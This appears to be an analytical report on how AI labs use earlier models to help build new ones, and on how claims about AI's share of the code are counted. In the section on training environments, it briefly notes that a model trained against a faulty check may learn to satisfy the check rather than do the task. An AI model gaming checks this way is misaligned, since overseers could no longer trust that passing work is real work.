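# How AI Labs Use Earlier Models to Build New Ones: Measuring the Share of the Work and Its Effects

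## How an earlier model can help build the next one

Large language models are programs that produce text one piece at a time. The companies that make the most capable ones, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, now use earlier models to help build new ones. People at these companies hand a growing part of AI R&D, the research and engineering work of making AI models, to an earlier model. That can be a finished model, often already on sale, or an early version of the model being built. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) described that model as "instrumental in creating itself", and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that more than 80% of newly accepted code came from the company's model Claude. The first claim concerns help at particular steps, while the second concerns where lines of code came from. Telling such claims apart takes some knowledge of how a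 lab makes a model.

### The stages of making a model

Training has two main parts. In pretraining, the model learns from a vast body of text to predict how a passage continues. The standard metric for this stage is loss, which *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes as a measure of how well the raw model can compress the information in text. In reinforcement learning, which follows, the model attempts many tasks, a scoring procedure rewards the better attempts, and the training program adjusts the model to make similar attempts more likely. In this stage the model learns to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful assistant.

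That picture is too simple for tracking who does what. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that follows AI progress, lists more than sixty tasks that go into making a model. (O\*NET is the standard American catalogue of what people do in about 1,000 jobs.) Epoch AI considered sorting the tasks by training stage but decided against it, partly because jobs like writing code for experiments turn up at every stage. It sorted them by phase of research instead: decide, design, build, run, analyse, communicate. A lab repeats these phases many times, and the ideas that survive go into the main training run for the new model.

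An earlier model can suggest and rank research ideas, but it seems to contribute least to the first step, choosing what to try. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, the standard tests for models, and sometimes beat human experts. But in daily use at OpenAI, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the output of researchers' coding agents, which *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts by Epoch AI's categories. A coding agent is a language model that can read files, edit code, run programs and act on the results over many steps. The small share may understate the agents' influence, since a decision takes far fewer words than a program, but it fits Anthropic's view that Claude still has a large gap to close in choosing goals.

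The lab then gathers training data. It collects text, removes what is worthless or harmful, and increasingly has models write new text, known as synthetic data. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in July 2025, describes models filtering training data on a massive scale, a job that used to require human judgement. The need for synthetic data will probably grow. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites a projection that after 2028 the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. Some AI-written material also enters the training data indirectly. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) notes that labs train on selected code from software repositories. GitHub, which hosts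 a large part of the world's code, counted 7.38 billion code submissions in September 2026, over five times the figure for September 2025. The number rose while developers were starting to use coding agents.

The best-established use of an earlier model is writing the code for training and experiments. This code has to run an experiment, spread it over many machines and waste as little computing time as possible. Participants in the Georgetown workshop said engineering, especially coding, was already among the areas where AI gave them the most value.

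Somebody has to watch a training run, and a large one can take three months or more. Epoch AI's list of tasks includes catching problems as they emerge and correcting the run's course. An agent can read the logs, flag odd readings and look for the cause of a crash. In March 2026, Chan, Padarath and colleagues still found little data on how effective such help was. By September, OpenAI was reporting that its staff were using agents notably more for monitoring runs and for technical help. Several of its teams had held office hours for colleagues whose experiments would not run, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Researchers there evidently now ask an agent first, though falling attendance doesn't measure how often the agent is right.

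Reinforcement learning needs tasks, which labs call environments. Each environment has a setting to act in, a goal and a way to score the attempt. For example, it might contain a broken program and a hidden set of checks that pass only if the model repairs it. Writing environments by hand is slow. One company employee told the workshop about using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand, far more than one person could have made alone. The checks also need to be correct, because a model that trains on a task with a faulty check may learn to satisfy that check rather than complete the task.

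The last stages are testing and release. In testing, an earlier model can write test questions, grade answers, draw charts and look for patterns across many runs. After release, agents can help keep the service stable as traffic changes. OpenAI says its people still decide whether to release a model.

### One code change, from request to merge

An agent consists of a language model, which only produces text, and an ordinary program, which Sunehag calls the controller. The controller assembles the text that the model receives, checks the model's answer and decides whether to try again. When the answer contains a command, such as one to open a file, the controller carries it out and adds the result to the model's next input. This exchange repeats as often as the task requires.

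Suppose a training program stops for four minutes every time it saves its progress. An engineer asks an agent to make the saving happen in the background without changing the contents of the saved files. The agent finds and reads the code that does the saving and the code that depends on it, then edits two files. It runs the tests, which are small programs that check whether the code still behaves as it should. One test fails because training now changes some of the numbers before the program has finished writing them out. The model receives the error message and adds a step that copies the numbers first. The tests then pass, and the agent submits the change for review as a list of every line it added or removed, with a short explanation.

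When an agent is credited with completing a task, an engineer may well have stepped in to correct it along the way. OpenAI looked at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours and found that more than half of the successful ones involved at least one human intervention.

The reviewer can be a person, another model, or both in turn. At Anthropic, a version of Claude checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they can be accepted, while engineers direct and review the work. Human review has become a bottleneck there. Once a change is approved, it is merged into the company's shared codebase, where other people's work builds on it. Merged code is a natural thing to count because every change leaves a record, but the count misses work such as throwaway scripts, experimental code that is never merged, and everything researchers do besides coding.

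For most of the period from 2023 to 2025, people at Anthropic asked a chatbot for a short piece of code and copied the answer into their own editor. Agents that could edit entire files came next. Current agents also run the code and delegate hours of work to other agents, so the engineer who made the request may see only the final result.

### Three practices that are easy to confuse

Labs used one model's output to train another well before coding agents existed. The earlier model writes examples for the new one to learn from, or it grades the new model's attempts. The grade then serves as the reward signal, which is the score that reinforcement learning trains the new model to increase. Researchers call this grading "LLM-as-a-judge", and Toner and colleagues say it is used in many parts of AI research. In these roles the earlier model doesn't edit code or run experiments, but its tendencies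 and mistakes can pass directly into the new model.

Using a finished model as a tool is different from training a new model on its output. In the example of the slow saving program, the agent's work makes the training program waste less time, but the new model need not learn from anything the agent wrote.

A lab can also use an early version of an unfinished model to help develop that model. Training produces a series of saved versions, and a promising one may be useful long before the last is ready. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.3-Codex. People used early versions to improve the training and support the launch of later ones. No version rewrote itself, so "creating itself" describes the process only loosely. The practice shortens the development loop because an improvement starts helping with the work before the model that contains it is finished.

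Real cases combine these uses. The employee with the thousand environments used a model as a tool to make training material for future models. So a statement that AI "helped train" a model could refer to any of the three uses, and if it refers only to generating data or grading, labs have done that for years.

### Why labs use new models before the public does

A model becomes useful inside a lab before it is ready to sell. Before release, the lab still has to test it, add safeguards and prepare to serve large numbers of customers. Anthropic's chart of code output marks the date when staff got access to its model Mythos Preview separately from the release. According to Toner and colleagues, researchers often start using new models for their work during this period. Part of their evidence comes from private conversations with company staff, which outsiders cannot check, but the companies'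 publications are consistent with the claim.

A better AI assistant is most valuable to a company racing to build an even better one, and that company's staff are unusually good at using it. They know the model's strengths and weaknesses and can choose suitable tasks. AI research is also the work they know best, so they tend to develop and test new models with that work in mind. In research on its own engineers, Anthropic says they are in a privileged position partly because they get early access to new tools. Chan, Winter and colleagues write that an improved model can go back into software research almost immediately, while hardware gains usually wait years for manufacturing and construction.

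This means that the models on sale can lag behind the ones the companies use for research, and that the companies hold most of the evidence about the practice.

### Recursive self-improvement

In 1964 the computer scientist I. J. Good wrote that the first machine smarter than people would set off an "intelligence explosion". The process he had in mind is now called recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems design and build their own successors, in the full sense without people. The *Technical primer* published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2026 uses the term for full automation that needs no human intervention, and calls the growing delegation that exists today "AI R&D automation". Anthropic similarly defines RSI as a system that can design and develop its successor fully autonomously, and in June 2026 the company wrote that "we are not there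 yet".

Sunehag sets a different test, under which a system shows recursive gain if the successor it helps to build is better at improving AI. The successor must either need less work to make a next improvement of similar size or make a bigger one with the same resources. For RSI, such gains must continue along a whole chain of systems. A lab with no people in it would pass the first test but fail Sunehag's if every new model took more work than the last. A lab where people still chose the direction would fail the first test but could in principle pass Sunehag's, which requires only that each system help to produce the next.

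Current practice falls short of the first test mainly because of the decisions people still make. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that people set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and choose whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. By its own measurements, it had achieved an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argues that labs must avoid RSI without human oversight, given how uncertain they are about alignment (whether models reliably act as their makers intend).

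Some observers see today's delegation as an early stage of Good's loop, while others see it as better tooling, comparable to the move from machine code to modern programming languages. Similar feedback existed before AI, since better computer chips run better chip-design software. Chan, Winter and colleagues think AI may differ in how much of the work on its successor the product itself does. Researchers grade this by automation level, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy).

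### Questions to ask about a claim

Labs have started to publish figures on how earlier models help build new ones. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking three things: how much of AI R&D the AI performs, how well the company oversees its agents' actions, and how the company allocates its computing power. Readers need to ask about more than these three things to assess a claim like "AI writes 90% of our code" or "this model helped create itself", because the answer to one question rarely answers the next.

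1. What did the earlier model do? The answer should name the model, finished or unfinished, and the stages at which people used it. Grading answers and repairing a training run are both "help".
2. How much of the work did it do? A percentage means little until one knows what it is a percentage of: merged lines, all code, or all research tasks.
3. How well did it do the work? A large share of the code is compatible with frequent human correction, and with mistakes that nobody has found yet.
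4. How much faster did people work? Agents can produce a great deal that nobody would otherwise have bothered to make, so more output need not mean that the same work took less time.
5. What effect did this have on the models? Researchers may finish their code sooner and then wait for computing power. OpenAI makes the general point that a failure at any part of the research process can hold up the entire loop.
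6. Under whose oversight did it happen? Chan, Padarath and colleagues require two things for oversight, that someone understands the process and that they exercise informed control over it. A person who approves changes without understanding them meets neither condition.

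## What the earlier model did in the reported cases

Companies tend to be fairly open about the stage at which an earlier model helped. They can rarely say reliably what would have happened without the help, because a lab trains each model once and has no version made without AI to compare it with.

### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. The company says the model was "instrumental in creating itself", and its evidence is a list of about a dozen tasks, which it sums up as debugging the training, managing the deployment and diagnosing test results.

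During training, researchers used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to monitor and debug the run. The agent tracked patterns, analysed the quality of interactions and proposed fixes. It also built applications that showed researchers how the new model's behaviour differed from that of older ones. Around the release, engineers used Codex to adapt the harness, or controller, which is the ordinary program around the model. The agent found bugs in how the harness laid out the model's input and worked out why the service rarely reused results it had already computed. After the launch, it adjusted the number of machines in use as traffic rose and fell.

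OpenAI gives the most detail about testing. One researcher wanted to know how much more work the new model, GPT-5.3-Codex, got done per turn. The model wrote simple text-matching rules to estimate how often the agent asked for clarification, how often users reacted well or badly, and how far each task had advanced. It ran the rules over all the session logs and reported that users were happier and that the agent made more progress with fewer questions. The model therefore designed the measure that showed its own improvement, and OpenAI doesn't mention checking the rules against a person's reading of the same logs. In another case, a data scientist built new data pipelines with the model, which then summarised thousands of data points in under three minutes.

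Much of this help came late, when the model was largely built and users were already trying it, and a smooth launch doesn't change what a model has learned. The help most likely to have shaped the model is the monitoring, debugging and proposed fixes during training. OpenAI gives few details about this work and does not report how many faults the agent found or how many of its fixes people accepted. Catching one fault early might save anywhere from an hour to weeks of computing.

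It is also not quite clear which model did the work. Codex is a product that ran on older models, such as GPT-5.2-Codex, before February. OpenAI credits "early versions" of the new model with the debugging in one paragraph and "Codex" in another. If an older, finished model did much of the work, an earlier model still helped to build a new one, but the new model did less to create itself.

OpenAI offers its staff's impressions as evidence of what would have happened without Codex's help. The team was "blown away", and many researchers and engineers described their jobs as fundamentally different from two months before. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77.3% against 64.0% for GPT-5.2-Codex. On SWE-Bench Pro, which tests real software engineering, the score rose from 56.4% to 56.8%. These scores don't show how much of either gain came from Codex's help,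 since there is no version of the model built without it for comparison.

The press was quickly sceptical of the announcement. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI's Latest AI Was Created Using "Itself," Company Claims*, wrote that the model had only helped human coders with some of their tasks, which is far from AI building new models by itself. That is a fair summary of what OpenAI documented, but it may understate the model's help with the training run, where an unnoticed fault can ruin a lot of expensive work.

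### Claude Code and Cowork

Claude now writes most of the code for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. As of June 2026, Boris Cherny, who created the tool and heads its team, had not written any code by hand for eight months, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *The head of Claude Code hasn't 'written a line of code'*.

Engineers use the current Claude Code to write the next version, much as programmers have long used a compiler, which translates code into instructions for a machine, to translate the next version of the same compiler. Their changes go into the harness. The model inside it, the billions of numbers set by training, stays the same until Anthropic trains another. Cherny's eight months also show how only one person works, and they don't show how much Cherny specified in advance or rejected and sent back.

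Cowork, an agent for people who don't program, is the better documented case. Anthropic released it as a preview in January 2026. Accounts differ on how much of the work Claude Code did. Cherny credits it with "all" of Cowork in Axios' *Anthropic's viral new work tool wrote itself* (2026), and with "pretty much" all the code in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Cowork was built in under two weeks using Claude Code*. He told Fortune (2026) that the team largely used Claude Code "to do the legwork". In all three accounts, the job took about a week and a half.

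In the Axios article, Felix Rieseberg, who worked on Cowork, said the team described what it needed, let Claude handle the implementation, and steered as the work went on. The team spent more time on product and architecture decisions than on individual lines of code. Claude therefore wrote most or all of the code.

The week and a half is a poor measure of the time saved, because the team had already explored ideas and built some prototypes, as The Decoder reported, and Claude Code gave it an extensive foundation. The team probably spent the sprint mainly on the user interface. The result was still unpolished, and at first only Claude Max subscribers with a Mac could use it. Programmers working by hand from the same prototypes and foundation might also have been fairly quick, but we don't know how quick.

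Cowork is also a product, and making it was not a step in making a model. Such products can contribute indirectly to the next model, because Anthropic's researchers use Claude Code in their own work and a better agent makes them more effective. But "Claude built Cowork" is a claim about software development, not about AI making AI.

### Faster training code: AlphaEvolve and the 52-fold test

In May 2025 Google DeepMind, Google's AI research arm, announced AlphaEvolve, a system that uses Gemini models to improve programs. It is one of the oldest reported cases, and the one that best answers what would have happened without the earlier model. An engineer supplies a working program and an automatic way to score it. Gemini proposes edits, and AlphaEvolve runs and scores each edited version. The best versions go into a pool, and the next round of edits starts from that pool. No person has to read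 the intermediate versions.

DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to speed up a kernel, a small and heavily used piece of code, that multiplies large matrices during Gemini's training. The chip has to cut each matrix into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the matrix's shape. AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule for choosing that size. DeepMind guided the search with half of a collection of realistic shapes and used the other half to check that the final rule also worked on new shapes. On average, the kernel ran 23% faster with the new rule than with the one experts had written, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

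The two percentages imply that the kernel took up about 5% of the training time. If code that takes up a fraction *f* of the training time becomes 1.23 times as fast, the total time falls by *f* × (1 − 1/1.23), or about 0.19*f*, which equals 1% when *f* is about 5%. Even a perfect search could not have saved more than about 5% of the training time by working on this kernel.

This claim is about as complete as such claims get. Existing Gemini models helped with the training code, people picked the kernel and defined the score, and without the new rule the training would have taken about 1% longer. However, the comparison is with the rule the experts had already written, not with what they could have found given more time. DeepMind said the system replaced weeks of expert effort with days of automated experiments. Its researchers called the gains from the wider loop moderate and said that feeding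 improvements into the next AlphaEvolve takes months. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic and the Chinese company MiniMax were reporting results from similar loops of proposing, running and scoring.

Anthropic repeats the same test for each new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

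The 1% is a saving in the training of a real model, while the 52-fold speed-up comes from an exercise, and Anthropic itself warns against reading it as a real-world training speed-up. The result depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code has. Experts had already tuned Google's kernel, whereas Anthropic's starting code must have had plenty of room if a person can make it four times as fast in a day. The figures also don't show that Claude is thirteen times as good as the researcher, because the human figure covers only eight hours of work and Anthropic doesn't state how long Claude worked or how much computing it used. The rise from 3 to 52 across models is more informative, since each model was given the same task. But people had set the goal and the measure of success in advance, so the test doesn't show whether Claude would have chosen to speed up that code.

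### Anthropic's project examples

*When AI builds itself* also describes an incident on Anthropic's live systems in which a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little written context and access to the computing cluster. Claude went through the running jobs, testing one environment setting at a time, until it found that an obscure debugging flag was the cause. It then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that it would normally take two to three days.

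This is the company's clearest example of an earlier model helping at the training stage. The engineer decided that the incident was worth attention and gave Claude access, and Claude chose the method. The two to three days are an estimate of how long people would have needed. That seems believable for a fault of this kind, but the case is one success that the company selected. Readers would also need to know how often engineers hand over such an incident and get nothing useful back.

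In the second example, Claude delivered more than 800 fixes in April 2026 to the service that customers' programs use to reach Claude. The fixes cut one class of errors there to a thousandth of its former rate. The engineer who oversaw the work estimated that it would have taken a person four years. Anthropic could count the drop in errors, but the four-year estimate is harder to interpret because Anthropic lists the project among work that would not have happened otherwise. Without Claude, the errors would probably have remained and no one would have spent four years fixing them, so the estimate is unlikely to represent labour saved.

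That difference matters when adding up the hours saved. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models and studies their effect on research, considered why a surge of code at Anthropic might overstate the gain to research. One possible explanation was that AI speeds people up more than twentyfold on low-stakes code that nobody would have written before, and that such code is worth only 5% to 20% as much as normal code. The 800 fixes were worth having, but a company that values every such project at the hours a person would have needed will calculate very large savings on work it had been willing to leave undone.

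In the third example, people did little more than set the direction. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. This matters because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them, shared their findings and tried again. There were nine agents, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

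The score has a floor and a ceiling. The floor is how well the weak supervisor does on its own, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. A method's score is the share of the gap that it recovers:

share recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Anthropic reports that two human researchers recovered 23% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling after about a week, while the agents recovered 97%. If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, the researchers' method would reach 64.6% and the agents' would reach 79.4%.

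However, the agents had much more time. They ran for 800 hours in total, while two people working ordinary hours for a week put in about 80. The agents used about $18,000 of computing, or a little over $22 an hour. Cheap hours are a large part of what makes agents useful, so the result does indicate what a lab can get for its money. But it is weaker evidence about how one agent compares with one researcher over the same number of hours.

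Anthropic calls setting the direction the only meaningful role that a human played, but that role included choosing the problem and writing the scoring rubric. A question is much easier to answer once it has a floor, a ceiling and a way to score every attempt, and many questions in AI R&D are hard because nobody has put them in that form. The agents did design every experiment themselves, whereas the 52-fold test requires much less experimental design. The project is evidence of what Claude can do in research, but it doesn't show Claude improving its successor, because the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

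### MiniMax M2.7

MiniMax released its model M2.7 on 18 March 2026 and called it the company's first model "deeply participating in its own evolution", which was grander language than OpenAI had used. The phrase refers to two different activities.

The first is everyday help with experiments. MiniMax had an internal version of M2.7 build a harness for research agents. The harness handles data, training environments and computing infrastructure for several research groups, and keeps a memory between sessions. On the reinforcement learning team, a researcher starts by discussing an idea with the agent. The agent helps review the literature, keeps track of the agreed specification, prepares the data and launches the experiment. While the experiment runs, the agent reads the logs, analyses the measurements, fixes code and submits changes. Work like this might previously have needed several researchers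 from different teams, but people now step in only for critical decisions and discussions.

For this routine, MiniMax writes that M2.7 "is capable of handling 30%-50% of the workflow". It doesn't say whether it counted hours, tasks or steps, and being capable of that share doesn't mean M2.7 actually did it. The figure also applies only to the kind of work in that example. CnTechPost's *MiniMax releases next-gen AI model M2.7 with self-evolution capabilities* (2026) keeps that limit, applying the figure to "certain research and development scenarios". The Decoder's *Chinese AI model MiniMax M2.7 reportedly helped develop itself* describes the model as reportedly improving its reward-based training "on its own", which is hard to reconcile with a routine in which people bring the ideas and make the critical decisions.

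The second activity did run without people. MiniMax set M2.7 to improve a model's programming performance by changing its scaffold, the program around the model. For more than 100 rounds, M2.7 examined failed attempts, planned a change, edited the scaffold, ran the tests, compared the scores, and kept or reversed the change. It found better settings for how random and how repetitive the model's output could be. It also wrote more specific instructions and added a check for when the agent gets stuck repeating itself. Performance on MiniMax's internal tests rose by 30%.

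None of those changes required new training. Better instructions and settings make the agent more useful, and the agent may well help researchers build the next model, but the model itself is unchanged. The size of the gain is also uncertain. MiniMax doesn't say whether 30% means percentage points or a relative increase, and it mentions no separate set of test questions. A loop that keeps whatever raises the score will partly fit the particular questions it is tested on, which is why DeepMind held back half of its matrix shapes when it checked AlphaEvolve's rule.

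MiniMax also entered M2.7 in 22 machine learning competitions, each small enough to run on a single graphics chip. M2.7 had three 24-hour attempts and won medals in 66.6% of the competitions on average, compared with 75.7% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6. This suggests that M2.7 can carry out a small machine learning project from start to finish. However, the competitions weren't part of making M2.7, and the company presents them as a preliminary step towards development without human involvement, which it expects to come gradually.

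### The November 2026 releases

Neither of the big American launches of November 2026 led with a claim like the one for GPT-5.3-Codex. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) opens with what the models did in testing before release, such as designing electronic devices and solving problems in the physics of black holes. Its closest claim to self-building is that the models helped the company's engineers complete "otherwise-infeasible software migrations", which move software from one system to another. This is a strong claim about what couldn't have been done without the models, but Anthropic doesn't tie it to training them. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* has sections on professional work, computer use, code style and cybersecurity, but none on the models' part in their own development.

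The practice has not faded. In September, Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026) reported a company figure that is much broader than any claim about a single model. Such claims now tend to appear in separate reports on research. Outsiders have also begun to examine the evidence, but there are limits on what they may publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the assessors found most informative. Nearly all the information about the individual cases in the table below still comes from the company that did the work.

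| Case | Stage | Helper | What people did | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Training, testing and release | Early versions of the model; perhaps older models in Codex | Asked the questions and worked with the agent on the results | List of tasks and staff impressions; no baseline |
| Claude Code | Product development | Claude, through Claude Code | Directed the work | Statement by the head of the team |
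| Cowork | Product development | Claude, through Claude Code | Made product and architecture decisions; built earlier prototypes | Staff statements; a time, but no comparison |
| AlphaEvolve | Training code | Gemini models | Chose the kernel and defined the score | Measured against the experts' existing rule: 1% less training time |
| 52-fold code test | Test outside model production | Successive Claude models | Set the goal, the starting code and the checks | Repeated test, with an estimate for a human researcher |
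| Crashing training jobs | Training | Claude | Pointed Claude at the incident and gave it access | One incident; company's estimate of the normal time |
| 800 fixes | Service after release | Claude | One engineer oversaw the work | Counted drop in errors; engineer's estimate of the labour |
| AI safety project | Research outside model production | Nine Claude agents | Chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric | Measured against two researchers, who had far fewer hours |
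| M2.7 in experiments | Reinforcement learning research | M2.7 | Brought ideas and made critical decisions | Company's estimate of 30–50%, with no stated unit |
| M2.7 scaffold loop | Program around a model | M2.7 | Set the task | Before-and-after score on internal tests |

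## Counting the code written by AI

When companies describe how much of the work their models do, they most often quote the share of code that AI writes. They divide the amount of AI-written code by the total amount of code, but they differ on what to count in each. These choices can change the result by thirty percentage points for the same month of work.

### What goes into the fraction

The numerator, the amount of code counted as AI-written, depends partly on the tool. A completion tool suggests the next few lines while a programmer types, so a company can count the suggestions that programmers accept. With a coding agent, it can count everything the agent drafted, or only the lines that people left unchanged. Some companies use the looser category "AI-assisted", which can include a whole change if an agent contributed to any of it.

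For the denominator, a company can count only merged lines or include scripts and experimental code that it never merges. If it counts changes instead of lines, a one-character fix has the same weight as a 5,000-line change.

The company also needs a record of who wrote what. A completion tool can log each accepted suggestion. An agent can sign the changes it submits, or the company can compare merged lines with the saved text of agents' sessions. All these methods miss some code. If an engineer pastes in a function from a chat window, the record will probably show the engineer as the author. Other lines have neither a person nor an AI model as their author, because a conventional program generated them. Anthropic reports that its system for tracing merged lines to Claude has gaps, and that the lines it doesn't trace to Claude include auto-generated code. Both problems make Claude's share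 look smaller relative to people's than it is.

Outsiders have no such records and must infer authorship from the code itself. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (Nolan, 2026) mentions a study in *Science* of Python code on GitHub, which found that AI wrote about 29% of the functions from the United States and a smaller share elsewhere. This figure is a share of functions, which are named blocks of code that each do one job, so it uses yet another unit.

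An invented example shows how much the definitions matter. Suppose a lab merges 100,000 lines of code in a month. Agents wrote 60,000 of them, which nobody altered, and drafted another 20,000, which people then rewrote. People wrote the remaining 20,000 themselves. AI's share is 60% if only the unaltered lines count, and 80% if the drafts count too. In the same month, agents also wrote 100,000 lines of throwaway code, such as scripts that draw one chart or check one file. Including those lines in the total raises the two shares to 80% and 90%.

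| What counts as AI's code | Merged lines only | Merged and throwaway lines |
|---|---|---|
| Only lines that people left unaltered | 60% | 80% |
| Those lines and the drafts that people rewrote | 80% | 90% |

The lab could truthfully publish 60%, 80% or 90%, depending on what it counts. A reader who sees only the 80% figure can't tell whether it includes rewritten drafts or throwaway scripts.

### The forecast of 90%

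In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in an interview that within three to six months AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code". He added that AI might be writing essentially all of it in twelve months, although programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make the overall design decisions.

Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. About six months later, The Information, a technology news site, interpreted the forecast as covering "all code". On that reading it was badly wrong, since the *Science* figure from the following January was 29%. But Amodei was by then citing his own company, saying in September 2025 that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. In a conversation that autumn with Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, he said the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and a number of companies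 it worked with. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all code at Anthropic, Amodei said it did on many teams, but "not uniformly". Several news articles reported the 90% as a fact about the whole company.

In October 2025 Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, published *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, which checked the claim. Redwood relied on Amodei's public statements, an Anthropic employee's claim of 90% at a conference, and private conversations with other employees. It had no measurements from the codebase.

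Redwood first had to decide what would make the forecast true. It charitably took Amodei to be talking about Anthropic alone. It counted the kind of code that human employees write or might have written, and took merged code as the best measure of that. It excluded synthetic data, code that models produce during reinforcement learning, and probably one-off scripts. It included code that nobody would have bothered to write without AI, provided it was the kind a person might have written.

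By that definition, Redwood estimated that AI wrote about 50% of merged lines across the company. A minority of teams had reached about 90%. AI's company-wide share of all code that was at all useful, including scripts that ran once, was probably closer to 90% than 50%, though Redwood thought this was hard to measure. Redwood concluded that the prediction had not come true, and guessed that a reasonable version of it would take 9 to 15 months from March 2025 instead of 3 to 6.

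The 50% estimate is rough, and outsiders cannot check the conversations behind it. But much of the disagreement was over definitions. Redwood itself believed that Amodei's 90% was roughly right for the wider count and for certain teams. It objected that most people take "90% of the code" to mean the code that engineers merge, and that Amodei had not clearly corrected them. It noted that he had an incentive to make both his forecast and AI progress look good. It asked Anthropic to publish the figure in an official document, such as the system card (the safety and testing report that accompanies a model), and to explain how the company had measured it.

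### What the companies have published since

Anthropic's next figures were no more exact. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, wrote that AI produced all of his code and "pretty much 100%" of the rest of the company's. An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company-wide figure was between 70% and 90%, and that Claude Code wrote about 90% of its own code. The 20-point range suggests that either teams varied widely or the company had not settled on a definition.

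The report of June 2026 finally supplied one. Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code that Anthropic merged in May, up from low single digits before Claude Code appeared as a preview in February 2025. In a footnote, Anthropic explained that its leaders' public estimates of 90% or more also covered scripts and experimental code. That probably explains the figure given by its finance chief, Krishna Rao, who, according to TechSpot, had said on a podcast that Claude wrote "90%-plus" of the company's code. Both figures still circulated. The Next Web put 80% in its headline about the report, while The Decoder used the headline *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

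Another figure appeared in the autumn in an amended version of Anthropic's S-1, the document a company files with the American securities regulator before it sells shares to the public. 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), an item on a Chinese financial news site, reports from the filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the codebase in September 2026. If "contributions" means merged lines, this updates the 80% figure from May. The item's wording may be unreliable, because the site states that AI generated it from third-party data.

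Other headlines that autumn applied the same percentage to different things. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), an article about the S-1, applied it to Claude's code, and Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) to Anthropic's code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) gave roughly 90% for the product Claude Code. Readers who see "90%" in the press therefore need to check whether it covers a product, a team or a company.

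If the S-1 figure refers to merged lines, Amodei's forecast came true for Anthropic between May and September 2026, 14 to 18 months after he made it and at least most of a year late. Redwood's guess of 9 to 15 months was a little early or about right, depending on how many of Claude's lines the May count missed.

Google's figures form the tidiest series. Jacobs's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* reports a rise from about a quarter in October 2024 to half in late 2025 and about 75% in 2026. Google describes the latest share as new code that AI generates and engineers then review. None of the three figures comes with a formula, so it is unclear whether a line still counts as AI's after a reviewer has rewritten it. The tools also changed a good deal over those years. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, describes engineers as moving towards directing agents, which is different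 from accepting suggestions as they type. If Google went from counting accepted suggestions to counting agents' drafts, some of the rise would come from the change in method, though probably not most of it, since every other company's figures rose too. The share covers all of Google, which makes many things besides Gemini, so it can't show how much of the code behind a new Gemini model came from an older one. Some teams at Google DeepMind also use Anthropic's Claude Code, so some of the AI code there may not come from Google's own models.

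| Company | Period | AI's share | What the share covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | October 2024 | About 25% | The company's code, with no formula |
| Google | Late 2025 | 50% | The company's code, with no formula |
| Google | 2026 | About 75% | New code that engineers review |
| Anthropic | Before February 2025 | Low single digits | Merged lines |
| Anthropic | January 2026 | 70% to 90% | The company's code, with no formula |
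| Anthropic | May 2026 | Over 80% | Merged lines that the company can trace to Claude |
| Anthropic | June 2026 report | 90% or more | Leaders' estimate, including scripts and experimental code |
| Anthropic | September 2026 | Over 90% | Contributions to the codebase |

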